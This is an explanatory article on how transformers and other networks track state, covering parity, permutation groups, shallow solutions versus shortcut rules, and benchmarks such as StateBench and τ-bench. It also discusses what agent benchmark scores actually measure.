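# Shortcuts in state-tracking tasks and what they do to the validity of agent benchmarks

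## State tracking, parity and agent benchmarks: the basic ideas

State tracking means working out the current state of a system from its starting state and a sequence of changes. Language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, encounter it in stories whose characters move around, code whose variables change, and customer orders that have been amended. A correct final answer is only weak evidence that a model followed the changes, and a test that checks only that answer can give full marks to a model that followed none of them. This is most worrying for agents, which are language models with software tools that let them act as well as write, because much of the public evidence about what agents can do consists of benchmark scores.

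### State and update

The state of a system is the set of facts at a given moment that determine how later changes, called updates, will affect it. For example, if three cups stand in a row with a coin under one of them, the state is the order of the cups, and each swap is an update. The state doesn't include the history of swaps. If two different shuffles leave the cups in the same order, any later swap will have the same result in both cases, so there is no need to know which shuffle took place.

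A variable in a program works the same way. After x = 4 and then x = x + 5, the state is 9. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the general form as q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where the state q_t after update t depends on the previous state q_{t−1} and on the update σ_t. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts assignments by how heavily the new state depends on the previous one. A line that sets x to 2 makes everything earlier irrelevant to x, so a reader can find the last such line and ignore the lines before it. A reader can't do this with a line that adds 3 to x or swaps x with y. A long list of updates is therefore not necessarily hard to track.

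Airline booking is a messier case. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent helps a simulated customer book, change or cancel flights. The state is the content of a database, which the agent can read or write only through tool calls, which are commands to a program that carries out the action and returns a short result. The state can include facts that the customer never mentions. In the benchmark's retail half, for example, the shop's rules allow only one modification of a pending order, so what the agent may do with the next request depends on whether someone has already modified the order.

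### Two swaps, and what parity leaves out

Suppose three cups stand in a row in the order A B C. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 gives B A C, and then swapping those in positions 2 and 3 gives B C A. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order, again starting from A B C, gives A C B and then C A B. The updates are the same, but changing their order changes which cup ends up in every position.

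A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Three objects have six permutations, a set called S3, and five objects have 120, a set called S5. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that any permutation breaks down into swaps of two objects. Its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The number can vary, because one can always add a swap and undo it, but it is always even or always odd for a given permutation. Starting from A B C, the even arrangements are A B C, B C A and C A B, and the odd ones are B A C, A C B and C B A.

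Both shuffles above used two swaps, so both results are even and parity cannot distinguish them. Parity depends only on the number of swaps, and the shuffles differed only in the order of the swaps. Knowing the parity still narrows six possible arrangements to three, so someone guessing from parity alone would be right one time in three instead of one in six. The same guesser would score 100% on a test of only whether the final arrangement was even. Li and colleagues found that some trained networks use parity in what they call a parity-associative algorithm, which first computes parity to rule out half the states, then combines updates in pairs to determine which of the remaining states is correct.

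Combining updates in pairs loses no information. "Swap positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3" is equivalent to the single update "move the first cup to the end", and one can work that out before looking at any cups. Eight updates become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. A thousand updates need ten rounds. This method, usually called the associative algorithm, works because permutations are associative, so one can combine any neighbours first as long as the left-to-right order stays the same.

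### Layers, activations and the trouble with long sequences

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A stack of layers revises these numbers. Each layer updates all positions at the same time, and the update at each position can use only the layer below's activations at that position and earlier ones. Liu and colleagues contrast this with recurrent networks, which pass a running state from one position to the next and so take as many steps as there are inputs.

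Suppose that a transformer followed the cups one swap at a time, with each layer computing the state after one more swap. A network with 40 layers could then follow only 40 swaps, and a longer prompt would not give it more layers. If the network combined updates in pairs, each layer could double the number of updates covered, but the fixed number of layers would still limit the total. This picture is idealised, since a real layer may do more or less than one update's work. The formal result behind it, as Lee (2026) states it in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, is that no transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve the S5 problem at every input length, provided that a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory holds.

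Lee also warns that a limit on arbitrarily long inputs does not explain a mistake on a particular short one, and his own experiment supports this. He gave a 27-billion-parameter model two rearrangements of five items and asked for the resulting state. Without visible reasoning, the model was right in 3 of 100 cases. Two updates cannot have exhausted the depth of a network that size. The model mostly copied the latest event as the new state, so it seems more likely that it skipped composing the rearrangements than that it lacked the depth to do so.

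When the same model used written steps (intermediate states written out before the answer), it got 96 of 100 right. It also made no errors at 8, 16 or 32 updates, where it used about 230 to 250 tokens per update. Each written state becomes input to a new pass through all the layers, so the amount of sequential computation can grow with the text. Errors returned at greater lengths, and at 256 updates only one of four runs got every state right, though four runs is a very small sample.

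The strongest recent models can track state over longer inputs before they fail. In Lee's test of 1,000 room swaps among five people, Claude Opus 5.5 solved all five documents by reasoning alone. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that Opus 5.5 and three other frontier models did well when updates only overwrote a value, but fell to chance on increments and swaps once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

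Researchers also look in a model's activations for a representation of the state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from them, such as which cup is in position 2. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace some activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes.

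### What people mean by a shortcut

Researchers apply the word "shortcut" to three things that call for quite different responses.

Suppose a lamp starts off and someone presses its button several times. You can work out whether it is on by following each change (on, off, on) or by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. Both methods always give the same answer, but counting needs no chain of intermediate states. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer is enough, in theory, to do such a count. They use "shortcut" to mean a solution of this kind, in which the number of sequential steps grows more slowly than the number of updates, and they regard it as desirable. A less loaded name is "shallow solution", meaning a method that computes the exact state, up to some length, in far fewer sequential steps than there are updates. A system that uses one has tracked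 the state, because the definition requires only that it take in the starting point and the updates and produce the current state.

In the older and more familiar sense, which is unfavourable, a shortcut rule gives right answers on the cases tested but wrong ones on other valid cases. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognised cows well but failed when the cow was on a beach, because they had learned to rely on grass.

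*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that language models use to track state. The test texts list the contents of seven boxes, then put objects in, take them out or move them, and finally ask what one box holds. When a text removed a jar from Box 2, the models marked the jar as removed without tying the removal to that box, so the jar became less likely to appear in the answer for any box. The shortcut matched the true state on every case in the original test because no two boxes contained the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues then wrote cases with a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, removed the pill from Box 0, and asked about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the second pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. Both are older models and answered without writing out intermediate steps, so the percentages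 don't describe current systems.

The remaining sense concerns the benchmark and need not involve a neural network. Some customers in τ-bench ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the database unchanged, but so does no response at all. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a trivial agent, a fixed program that returned only empty messages. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. This is a scoring flaw, because the benchmark gave credit to a system that tracked nothing.

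A shallow solution needs no repair unless the system will meet sequences longer than the solution covers. A shortcut rule calls for new test cases in which the rule's answer differs from the true state. A scoring flaw lies in the tasks or the grading, so studying a model's activations will never expose it, but running a program that does nothing will. Whether a computation counts as a shallow solution or a shortcut rule can depend on the test. For example, a network that combines updates in pairs through ten layers may be exact up to about 1,000 updates. If the valid inputs include sequences of 5,000, the same computation is right on the short cases and wrong on the long ones.

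### How an agent benchmark runs, and what its score is evidence for

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines several useful terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages and tool calls. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial, and a grader is the logic that scores some part of the trial. For example, an agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

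The airline half of τ-bench has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets an airline policy document and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, using a hidden script that says who the customer is and what they want. The two exchange messages, and the agent can call tools at any point, until the customer ends the conversation. The grader then compares the database with the one correct final version and checks that the agent's messages contain any required facts, such as a refund amount. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

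Final-state scoring grades an agent only by the state of the environment at the end. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains the advantage of this method, which is that many different paths may be correct and the grader need not prefer one. Because it ignores the path, though, it also misses any errors that leave the final state unchanged, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the shop's policy, but it can still score 1.

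Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, which uses tests to assess traits, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences up to 2024 and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Validity depends on the claim drawn from the score. Once the empty-message problem is fixed, a τ-bench score might be decent evidence that an agent can complete airline requests but poor evidence that the model inside it can follow a long chain of changes.

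### Notes, queries and unaided tracking

An agent that looks up a reservation before changing it hasn't cheated. A careful human clerk would do the same, since a colleague might have altered the booking in the meantime. Taking notes is just as legitimate. If the claim is that an agent knows the state of a booking when it acts, then reading the database is a good way to know it, arguably the best one. But a lookup doesn't show that the agent tracked the changes that led to that state, just as lifting a cup to find a coin doesn't show that someone followed the shuffle.

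Unaided tracking is the narrower ability to produce the current state from the starting state and the updates, without written steps, notes or queries. The list of updates may stay in view, but the model can record intermediate results only in its own activations. Claims about the depth of transformers concern unaided tracking, and an agent's score is relevant to them only if the agent had no other way to learn the state.

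A system can perform much better than the model inside it. For the 1,000-swap documents, Lee also had the model only list who swapped with whom, line by line, while an ordinary program applied the swaps to find who was in which room. In this small test, four models that had solved none of the five documents by reasoning alone solved all five with the program's help. The models themselves had not become any better at composing swaps, and because the lines followed a fixed format, a simple text-matching pattern did just as well in place of the model.

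## Which tracking problems have a shallow solution

The number of layers a network needs to track a state unaided depends on the kind of update. A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them, such as a row of cups or a variable that holds a whole number below 100. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can follow any finite automaton through T updates with log₂ T layers, rounded up. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough, however large T is.

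Both results limit the network's width as well as its depth. Without a width limit, a few layers could store the answer to every possible sequence, which would mean 10¹⁰⁰ answers for a hundred updates of ten possible kinds. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for networks whose width grows at most polynomially with T.

### Eight updates in three rounds

The construction with log₂ T layers combines updates in pairs. Each position holds a table that lists, for every state the system could be in before the update, the state it would be in afterward. With three states, the table [1 1 2] sends states 1 and 2 to state 1, and state 3 to state 2. A network can merge two tables before it has computed the actual state, by looking up each entry of the earlier table in the later one.

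Eight swaps of three cups can be combined in three rounds. In this example, a swaps positions 1 and 2, b swaps positions 2 and 3, and the order is a b a b b a a b. Doing a and then b moves the first cup to the end, and doing b and then a moves the last cup to the front. Round one combines neighboring swaps into four moves: first to end, first to end, last to front, first to end. In round two, the first two moves combine into "last to front", because moving the first cup to the end twice has the same effect, and the other two cancel out. Round three combines "last to front" with "do nothing", which leaves "last to front". This turns A B C into C A B, the same result as following the eight swaps one by one.

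A transformer can carry out these rounds with attention, which lets each position use activations from earlier positions. In the first layer, each position fetches the table from one place back and merges it with its own. In the second layer, it fetches from two places back, and in the third, from four. After three layers, the table at position 8 covers all eight updates, and the network reads off the entry for the starting state. Every position does this at once, so the same three layers also give the state after each of the first seven updates.

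Each further layer doubles the reach, so seven layers cover 100 updates and sixteen cover 64,000. The width also has to grow with the square of the number of states. The weights grow with T, because attention has to select exactly one position from more candidates.

### Why S3 is easier than S5

Parity needs only one layer. Attention averages over the whole sequence, which gives the number of swaps, and the feedforward part of the layer, which works on each position separately, converts that number to even or odd. Tracking all three cups depends on the order of the swaps, but a network can still do it by counting. The problem is equivalent to tracking a pointer on a clock face with three hours, where "advance" moves the pointer one place in the current direction and "reverse" flips the direction. There are six states (three positions and two directions), and their updates combine in exactly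 the way that the six permutations of S3 do. Order matters here too, since advance, reverse, advance returns the pointer to where it started, whereas advance, advance, reverse leaves it two places on. A network can find the final position without following the pointer by counting the reversals before each advance. The advance is worth +1 if that count is even and −1 if it is odd. The network then adds up these signed steps and takes the remainder after dividing by three. This takes two rounds of counting, however many updates there are.

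Mathematicians call a group (here, a set of rearrangements that contains all their combinations and a way to undo each one) solvable if it breaks down into a stack of counters like this. Each counter wraps around at a prime number, and the lower counters determine how to read the updates for the higher ones. S3 needs a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3. S4, the rearrangements of four objects, needs four counters. S5 doesn't break down this way. A counter modulo 2 can still track parity, but that leaves the 60 even rearrangements, a group called A5, which doesn't break down further and isn't a counter, because the order in which its rearrangements are applied affects the result. Pairwise combination still works for S5, but the depth it needs grows with the length of the sequence.

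Some updates, such as setting x to 2, are not rearrangements, because they destroy the old value and no later step can recover it. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton, including those with such updates, breaks down into groups that don't split further and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. Liu and colleagues used this theorem to show that if all the groups in an automaton are solvable, the depth a transformer needs depends on the number of states and not on T. In their construction, the feedforward layers still have to get wider as T grows, because they store the remainder for each possible count separately.

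Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, found a similar link between depth and group structure in diagonal state-space models, another family of networks, which pass a running state along the sequence. With finite precision, a single layer can't track any group in which order matters, even one as small as S3. Whether more layers can track a group depends on the chain of subgroups into which it breaks down.

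### Which limits are proved

The constructions above don't rest on any unproved assumption, but Liu and colleagues' proof that S5 has no fixed-depth solution assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In NC¹, each gate takes only a few inputs, but the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* places transformers and state-space models within TC⁰, while S5 is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If the two classes were the same, fixed-depth circuits could track S5.

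The theorem also doesn't give a length at which a particular network must fail, so we can infer little from it about what happens after 100 updates, the length Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports an experiment in which small transformers with 1 to 16 layers were trained on random updates from 19 automata to predict the state after every update. The table gives the percentage of correct states in the best of 20 training runs. A4 is the set of even rearrangements of four objects.

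| Problem | States | Solvable | 3 layers | 7 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | yes | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| S3 | 6 | yes | 47.4 | 100 | 100 |
| A4 | 12 | yes | 49.1 | 90.9 | 99.7 |
| S4 | 24 | yes | 22.0 | 50.8 | 99.9 |
| A5 | 60 | no | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |
| S5 | 120 | no | 14.6 | 32.8 | 99.3 |

S5 was much harder than S3, as the theory suggests, but solvability doesn't explain the rest of the table. S4, which is solvable, needed about as many layers as the unsolvable S5, and the unsolvable A5 needed fewer than the solvable A4. Neither result contradicts a theorem, since seven layers are enough in principle for any of these problems at this length. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to learn from because each correct answer carries more information.

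The best of 20 runs also overstates how well a typical run does. With nine layers, the best run on S5 got 86.3% of states right, while the median run got 40.1%. One layer is enough for parity in theory, but the median one-layer network scored 56.4%, not much better than guessing.

### Where the trained networks broke

Transformers that were highly accurate on sequences like those in training were less accurate on other sequences. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-bit strings with ones and zeros equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with different shares of ones. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from half. Their explanation is that the network counts the ones but has learned which counts are even only for the counts that appeared in training, roughly those near 20. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower on test strings whose number of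 ones was less common in training. It fell more for low counts than for high ones, perhaps because low counts had appeared in training mainly near the start of a string.

A shallow solution can turn into a shortcut rule. Counting the ones is a valid way to find parity, but the count can take values that never occurred in training. A system that stores only "even" or "odd" avoids this problem. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at 100% accuracy on every mixture of bits and on strings of up to 128 bits, while the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply soon after the training length of 40. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped the transformers with longer strings but didn't make them reliable.

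The LSTM also had an advantage in training. When the S5 training data included the correct state at only some positions, the LSTM still learned the task, but the transformers did worse. Ordinary text rarely gives the current state after each change, so it may be closer to this harder setting.

Liu and colleagues made the transformers robust by having them write the state after each update and biasing their attention towards recent tokens. With both changes, the transformers stayed accurate on unusual mixtures of bits and on longer strings. Writing the state alone didn't improve accuracy on longer strings, since a network can write the states without using them and still count over the whole input.

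### Sensitivity

Parity has a fixed-depth solution, and yet transformers struggle to learn a version that works at every length. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. For functions f whose answers are +1 or −1, they write it as

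s(x, f) = ¼ Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|²

where each flip that changes the answer adds exactly 1 to the sum. The average of s over all inputs of length n is the average sensitivity. For parity it is n, because every flip changes the answer. For a function that just returns the first bit, it is 1. For majority vote it grows with √n, since a single vote matters only when the result is close.

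Attention takes averages, so flipping one bit in a thousand changes an average by about a thousandth. To compute parity, the network has to amplify that small difference into the opposite answer, and longer inputs need more amplification. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and so can magnify small differences. Hahn and Rofin point out that in 2022 Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation to build by hand a transformer that in principle computes parity at every length. Chiang and Cholak also found that training could not reach that solution in practice.

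This is because the amplification also applies to errors. Hahn and Rofin proved that when average sensitivity grows in proportion to n, even tiny random changes to the weights alter the output substantially once the input is long enough. For parity in a wide network, the average squared change is at least about 1, as large as the change from a correct answer of +1 or −1 to an uninformative 0. A network trained on 20-bit strings needs only enough precision to distinguish 21 possible counts of 1s, and training can find weights that do this. To work at every length, the weights would have to be exactly right, so training would have to reach an isolated point in weight space.

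Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much the output changed when they disturbed the weights. For parity, the effect grew steadily with length. For the other three tasks (majority, the first bit, and the average of all bits), it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Writing out the parity after each bit removed the problem, at least up to the longest strings they tried, about 300 bits. Each step then depends only on the previous parity and one new bit, so its sensitivity doesn't depend on the string's length.

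The theorem concerns very long inputs and implies little about any particular finite length. It is proved for encoders, in which every position can draw on the whole input, whereas most language models let a position draw only on earlier ones. It describes which solutions are fragile, but not how training proceeds. It is a good explanation of why parity is hard to learn, but it doesn't prove that a given language model will fail.

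### Four kinds of assignment

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts tracking problems into four nested tiers, using the same breakdown into memory cells and counters. The tiers are easiest to see as lines of code. The last column gives the median sensitivity of the test items in StateBench, the paper's benchmark. Sensitivity is roughly the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result.

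| Tier | Typical update | How to find the final value of x | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | let x = 4, never changed | find the line that sets x | 0.08 |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | find the last line that sets x | 0.08 |
| Solvable | x = x + 5 | find the last line that sets x outright, then add the increments since | 0.76 |
| General finite | swap x and y | follow the values from variable to variable | 0.75 |

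"Aperiodic" means that repeating an update eventually stops making a difference. For example, setting x to 2 twice is the same as setting it once. Adding 5 to a counter that wraps around never settles, and neither does swapping two variables, because each second swap undoes the first. The solvable tier (the paper spells it "soluble") allows such cycles as long as they can be broken down into counters. The general tier has no restriction and includes S5.

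The third tier has a shallow solution because the increments can be added in any order. If x starts at 4, adding 5 and then 2 gives the same answer as adding 2 and then 5. With swaps, the effect on x depends on the values the other variables hold at that moment.

The paper examines which architectures can solve each tier with a single model that works at every length. This is stricter than Liu and colleagues' requirement, which allows different weights for different lengths. The answer depends heavily on numerical precision. Under one standard model of rounding, a transformer with fixed precision can handle only the r-trivial tier. An idealised transformer whose precision grows slowly with input length can handle every solvable problem. The claim that it can handle no others again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The boundary between the second and third tiers needs no such assumption,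 because parity is in the third tier and circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size provably can't compute it from AND, OR and NOT gates alone.

### How StateBench works

Each StateBench problem starts as a general one, with between 2 and 16 variables, a few lines that set a variable to a new constant, and many swaps. A swap takes three lines because a temporary variable has to hold one value while the other is copied. The generator makes the other three versions from this problem. For the solvable version, it replaces each copy with an increment that produces the same value. For the aperiodic version, it replaces each copy with the value itself, and for the r-trivial version, it replaces every assignment with the variable's initial value. The four versions therefore have the same number of variables and assignments in the same positions, so differences in score between tiers are unlikely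 to come from differences in length.

This design also makes the first tier very easy. Every variable ends with the value it started with, so a model that reads only the opening lines gets full marks. The second tier requires a real skill, finding the last relevant line in a long text, but the longest chain of dependent updates in both tiers has length zero. The longest chain is about 21,300 updates in the third tier and about 32,100 in the fourth.

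Each problem contains 8 to 64,000 assignments and appears in six formats: program code, instructions for filling spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through an unrelated essay. Every problem comes with one correct final state and four wrong ones, so it can be used as a multiple-choice or open question.

StateBench first trained models of 275 million parameters directly on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers learned the first two tiers at those lengths but didn't generalise reliably to longer problems. Those with rotary encoding, a common scheme for marking token positions, kept working up to about ten times the training length, while those with no position marking got worse as soon as problems exceeded it. On the general tier, transformers didn't fully learn even the lengths they had trained on.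 According to the paper's theory, a transformer can solve the r-trivial tier at every length, but training did not find such a solution.

The team ran the same test on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that keeps a grid of numbers and overwrites part of it at each token. It was perfect on the first three tiers up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest training problem. On the general tier, it learned to solve problems of the lengths it trained on, and the better of two variants stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths. Hybrids that mix its layers with attention layers did about as well.

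The two variants differ in whether an update can flip the sign of a stored number. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2025) argues that linear recurrent networks need such flips to track parity, so it was surprising that the variant without them passed the solvable tier. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example in which rounding to two decimals makes a repeated update alternate between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), which is enough to track parity. It is unknown whether the trained networks use rounding this way.

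Models trained on ordinary text did worse. The tests covered two open 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family and several smaller models, and each model's reported score was its best across the six formats. Nearly all did well on the r-trivial tier, and the 7-billion-parameter models reached about 90% on the aperiodic tier. On the general tier, no model did better than guessing at any length, even with only five answers to choose from.

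Some evidence suggests that the harder tiers matter outside the benchmark. The team measured sensitivity in CruxEval, a set of short Python functions, and found many samples with very low sensitivity and many with very high sensitivity. They infer that understanding real code often requires the kind of tracking found in the upper two tiers. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The mathematical link between high sensitivity and cyclic updates holds for finite problems like those in StateBench, and the paper does not establish how common such cycles are in natural text.

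### The frontier models, and a missing setting

The last test produced the frontier results mentioned earlier. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna succeeded on the first two tiers but fell to chance on the other two at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. They had to write out the final state instead of choosing among five options, so chance was close to zero rather than one in five. This is consistent with the paper's introduction, which describes the scores on the hardest problems as "near-zero".

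The models coped with the easier tiers, so long inputs can't be the whole problem. They failed on the third tier, even though a solution of fixed depth exists there, so the failures began before the solvability boundary, which lies between the third and fourth tiers. Performance drops between the second and third tiers, where sensitivity jumps from 0.08 to 0.76. This fits Hahn and Rofin's account better than it fits a limit on depth. However, the third tier also requires thousands of correct additions, while the second requires none, and this difference could also explain the drop.

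The paper, including its appendices, doesn't report whether the frontier models could write out their reasoning or run code, or how many tokens they were allowed. The meaning of the result depends on these conditions. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that standard transformers can struggle even to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of ones unless they can write many intermediate tokens. If StateBench didn't allow this, the scores are evidence about unaided tracking, and failure on long chains of swaps is roughly what the theory predicts.

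If a model fails when written reasoning is allowed, limited depth is a poor explanation. The model more likely made an error at some step or ran out of tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model in Lee's experiment wrote about 240 tokens per update. At that rate, 400 updates would take nearly 100,000 tokens and 64,000 updates about 15 million. A model with a terser notation would need far fewer, but it would still have to copy thousands of values without a mistake.

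If the models could run code, their failure would be more surprising, because a short script solves every tier at every length, and the problem is almost a program already in one of the six formats. The scores would then be evidence that the models didn't use the tool or used it badly, and almost no evidence of what the networks can track by themselves.

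## How networks trained on permutations come to use parity

The existence of a shallow solution doesn't determine which solution training will find. For three cups, a transformer could follow the changes one by one, combine them in pairs, or use two rounds of counting. Li and colleagues trained language models on long shuffles and looked for signs of each method. Using probes and activation patching, they found no network that followed the changes step by step or solved the whole problem by counting. Some networks combined changes in pairs throughout, while others first counted to get the parity and then used pairwise combination for the rest.

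### Four updates, two algorithms

Suppose the cups start as A B C and go through four updates:

1. swap the first two cups
2. move the first cup to the end
3. swap the last two cups
4. move the last cup to the front

Following these one at a time gives B A C, A C B, A B C and finally C A B.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring updates in pairs instead of working through the states in this order, and each layer doubles the number of updates covered. In the first layer, updates 1 and 2 combine into "swap the last two cups", and updates 3 and 4 combine into "swap the first two cups". The second layer joins these into "move the last cup to the front", which turns A B C into C A B.

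The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Updates 1 and 3 are single swaps, so they are odd. Updates 2 and 4 each amount to two swaps, so they are even. Two odd updates make an even total, which rules out B A C, A C B and C B A and leaves A B C, B C A and C A B. The order of the updates doesn't affect parity, so a few early layers can compute it for the whole sequence at once.

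To find which of the three even arrangements is right, the network still needs a second fact that picks out a single state once the parity is fixed. Li and colleagues call this the parity complement. The identity of the last cup would be enough. Updates 1 and 2 together move the second cup, B, to the end, and updates 3 and 4 together leave the last cup where it is, so B finishes last. Two arrangements end in B, C A B and A C B, and only C A B is even.

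Combining complements is messier than combining whole permutations. If updates 3 and 4 had moved the first cup to the end, knowing that B was last after update 2 would not have been enough to identify the new last cup, because the first cup could have been A or C. The network would also have needed the parity of the first two updates. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the combining rule open in their sketch of the algorithm. Different training runs settled on different complements, and the rule the networks learned looked brittle and perhaps partly memorised.

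These networks do more than guess from parity. On S5, a network that used parity alone would be right only one time in sixty, because parity gives one of the roughly 6.9 bits needed to identify one of the 120 states.

### Parity first, then the state

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations in both S3 and S5, and set aside a tenth of them for analysis. In most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, already trained on ordinary text. They then trained it on strings of permutation symbols, for 20 passes through the data, to predict the state after every update. For comparison they used other sizes of Pythia and several sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

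Networks that ended up with the parity-associative algorithm first learned to give the right parity through update 100, and only then learned the state itself. In networks that ended up with the associative algorithm, parity and state accuracy rose together. Both kinds of network improved by mastering longer and longer sequences, rather than by getting a little better at every length. The associative networks also tended to learn faster and reach a lower final error.

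Learning parity alone lowers the training loss, which may be why some networks learn it first. Li and colleagues penalised each prediction by −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct state. Spreading the probability evenly over the six states of S3 gives a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. Spreading it over the three states of the right parity gives ln 3, or about 1.10, a reduction of ln 2. The reduction is the same on S5, although 60 candidate states remain. Parity is hard for transformers to learn in a form that works at every length, but these sequences never exceeded 100 updates, and each one also supplied 99 shorter sequences to learn from.

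Both kinds of network got nearly every state correct on sequences up to about the training length, and then their accuracy collapsed. Li and colleagues defined a cut-off as the length at which accuracy falls below 98%, and measured it separately for the state and for its parity. The two cut-offs coincided in associative networks, but in parity-associative networks the parity cut-off came at a greater length, so over a range of lengths these networks gave wrong arrangements with the right parity. Associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative ones did.

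The networks may have collapsed because they learned pairwise combination only for the distances that came up in training. That seems more likely than a lack of depth, since twelve layers that each doubled the number of updates covered would reach 4,096 updates, far beyond the lengths at which these networks failed. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) groups the result with other solutions found by training networks of limited depth on sequences of particular finite lengths.

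### Why a high score doesn't identify the algorithm

One of Li and colleagues' side experiments shows the problem for testing. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 updates of each sequence, then on the first 25, the first 50 and finally all 100. They expected this schedule to favour the associative algorithm, because they thought parity would be less useful on short sequences. The schedule had no obvious effect. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. But after the stage with 25 updates, all five models predicted both parity and state perfectly. The difference appeared only at the next stage, when the two associative models extended their accuracy to 50 updates and the other three did not.

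The five models would have scored the same on a test at 25 updates, and more questions of that length would not have separated them, because they made no errors. To tell them apart, a tester has to use sequences longer than those in training and record whether each wrong answer has the right parity. Parity accuracy that holds at lengths where state accuracy has fallen is consistent with the parity-associative algorithm, but a different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

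This is harder to do with a commercial language model. Li and colleagues knew that training stopped at 100 updates, but an outsider rarely knows how long the update chains in a model's training data were. A perfect score at 100 updates could come from a method that works at 10,000 or from one that fails at 120.

### What decides between the two

The same network can learn either algorithm, and in some experiments two runs that differed only in the order of the training data ended up with different ones. Across many runs, though, the architecture and the starting weights had the most effect on which algorithm a model learned, and model size had little effect. Li and colleagues also tried training the models on a different task first. The table summarises the results for S3.

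| Network at the start | Preliminary task | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or random weights | none | roughly half each |
| Pythia, pretrained | none | mostly associative |
| Pythia, random weights | none | mostly parity-associative |
| Either, random weights | text from a topic model | always associative |
| Either, random weights | predicting parity | parity-associative |
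| Pythia, pretrained | predicting parity | consistently parity-associative |

The parity task has this effect because a network that already computes parity can build on it. The effect was strong enough to reverse the usual preference of pretrained Pythia models. Li and colleagues got the same outcome by adding a second training objective that forced an early layer to represent parity. When that objective also required the layer to keep the original update, the networks still learned the parity-associative algorithm but typically performed better on longer sequences. Using parity may therefore do less harm than losing the individual updates while computing it.

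The topic-model result is more puzzling because the networks' first task involved no shuffling. A topic model generates random documents from topics that each favour certain words. The "words" were the six permutations of S3, and each 100-word document mixed four topics. In one topic, a single permutation made up 94% of the words. Every network that first learned to predict the next word in these documents later learned the associative algorithm, and a second set of topics gave the same result. Training first on uniformly random documents didn't change the split between the two algorithms, so familiarity with the symbols alone can't be the cause.

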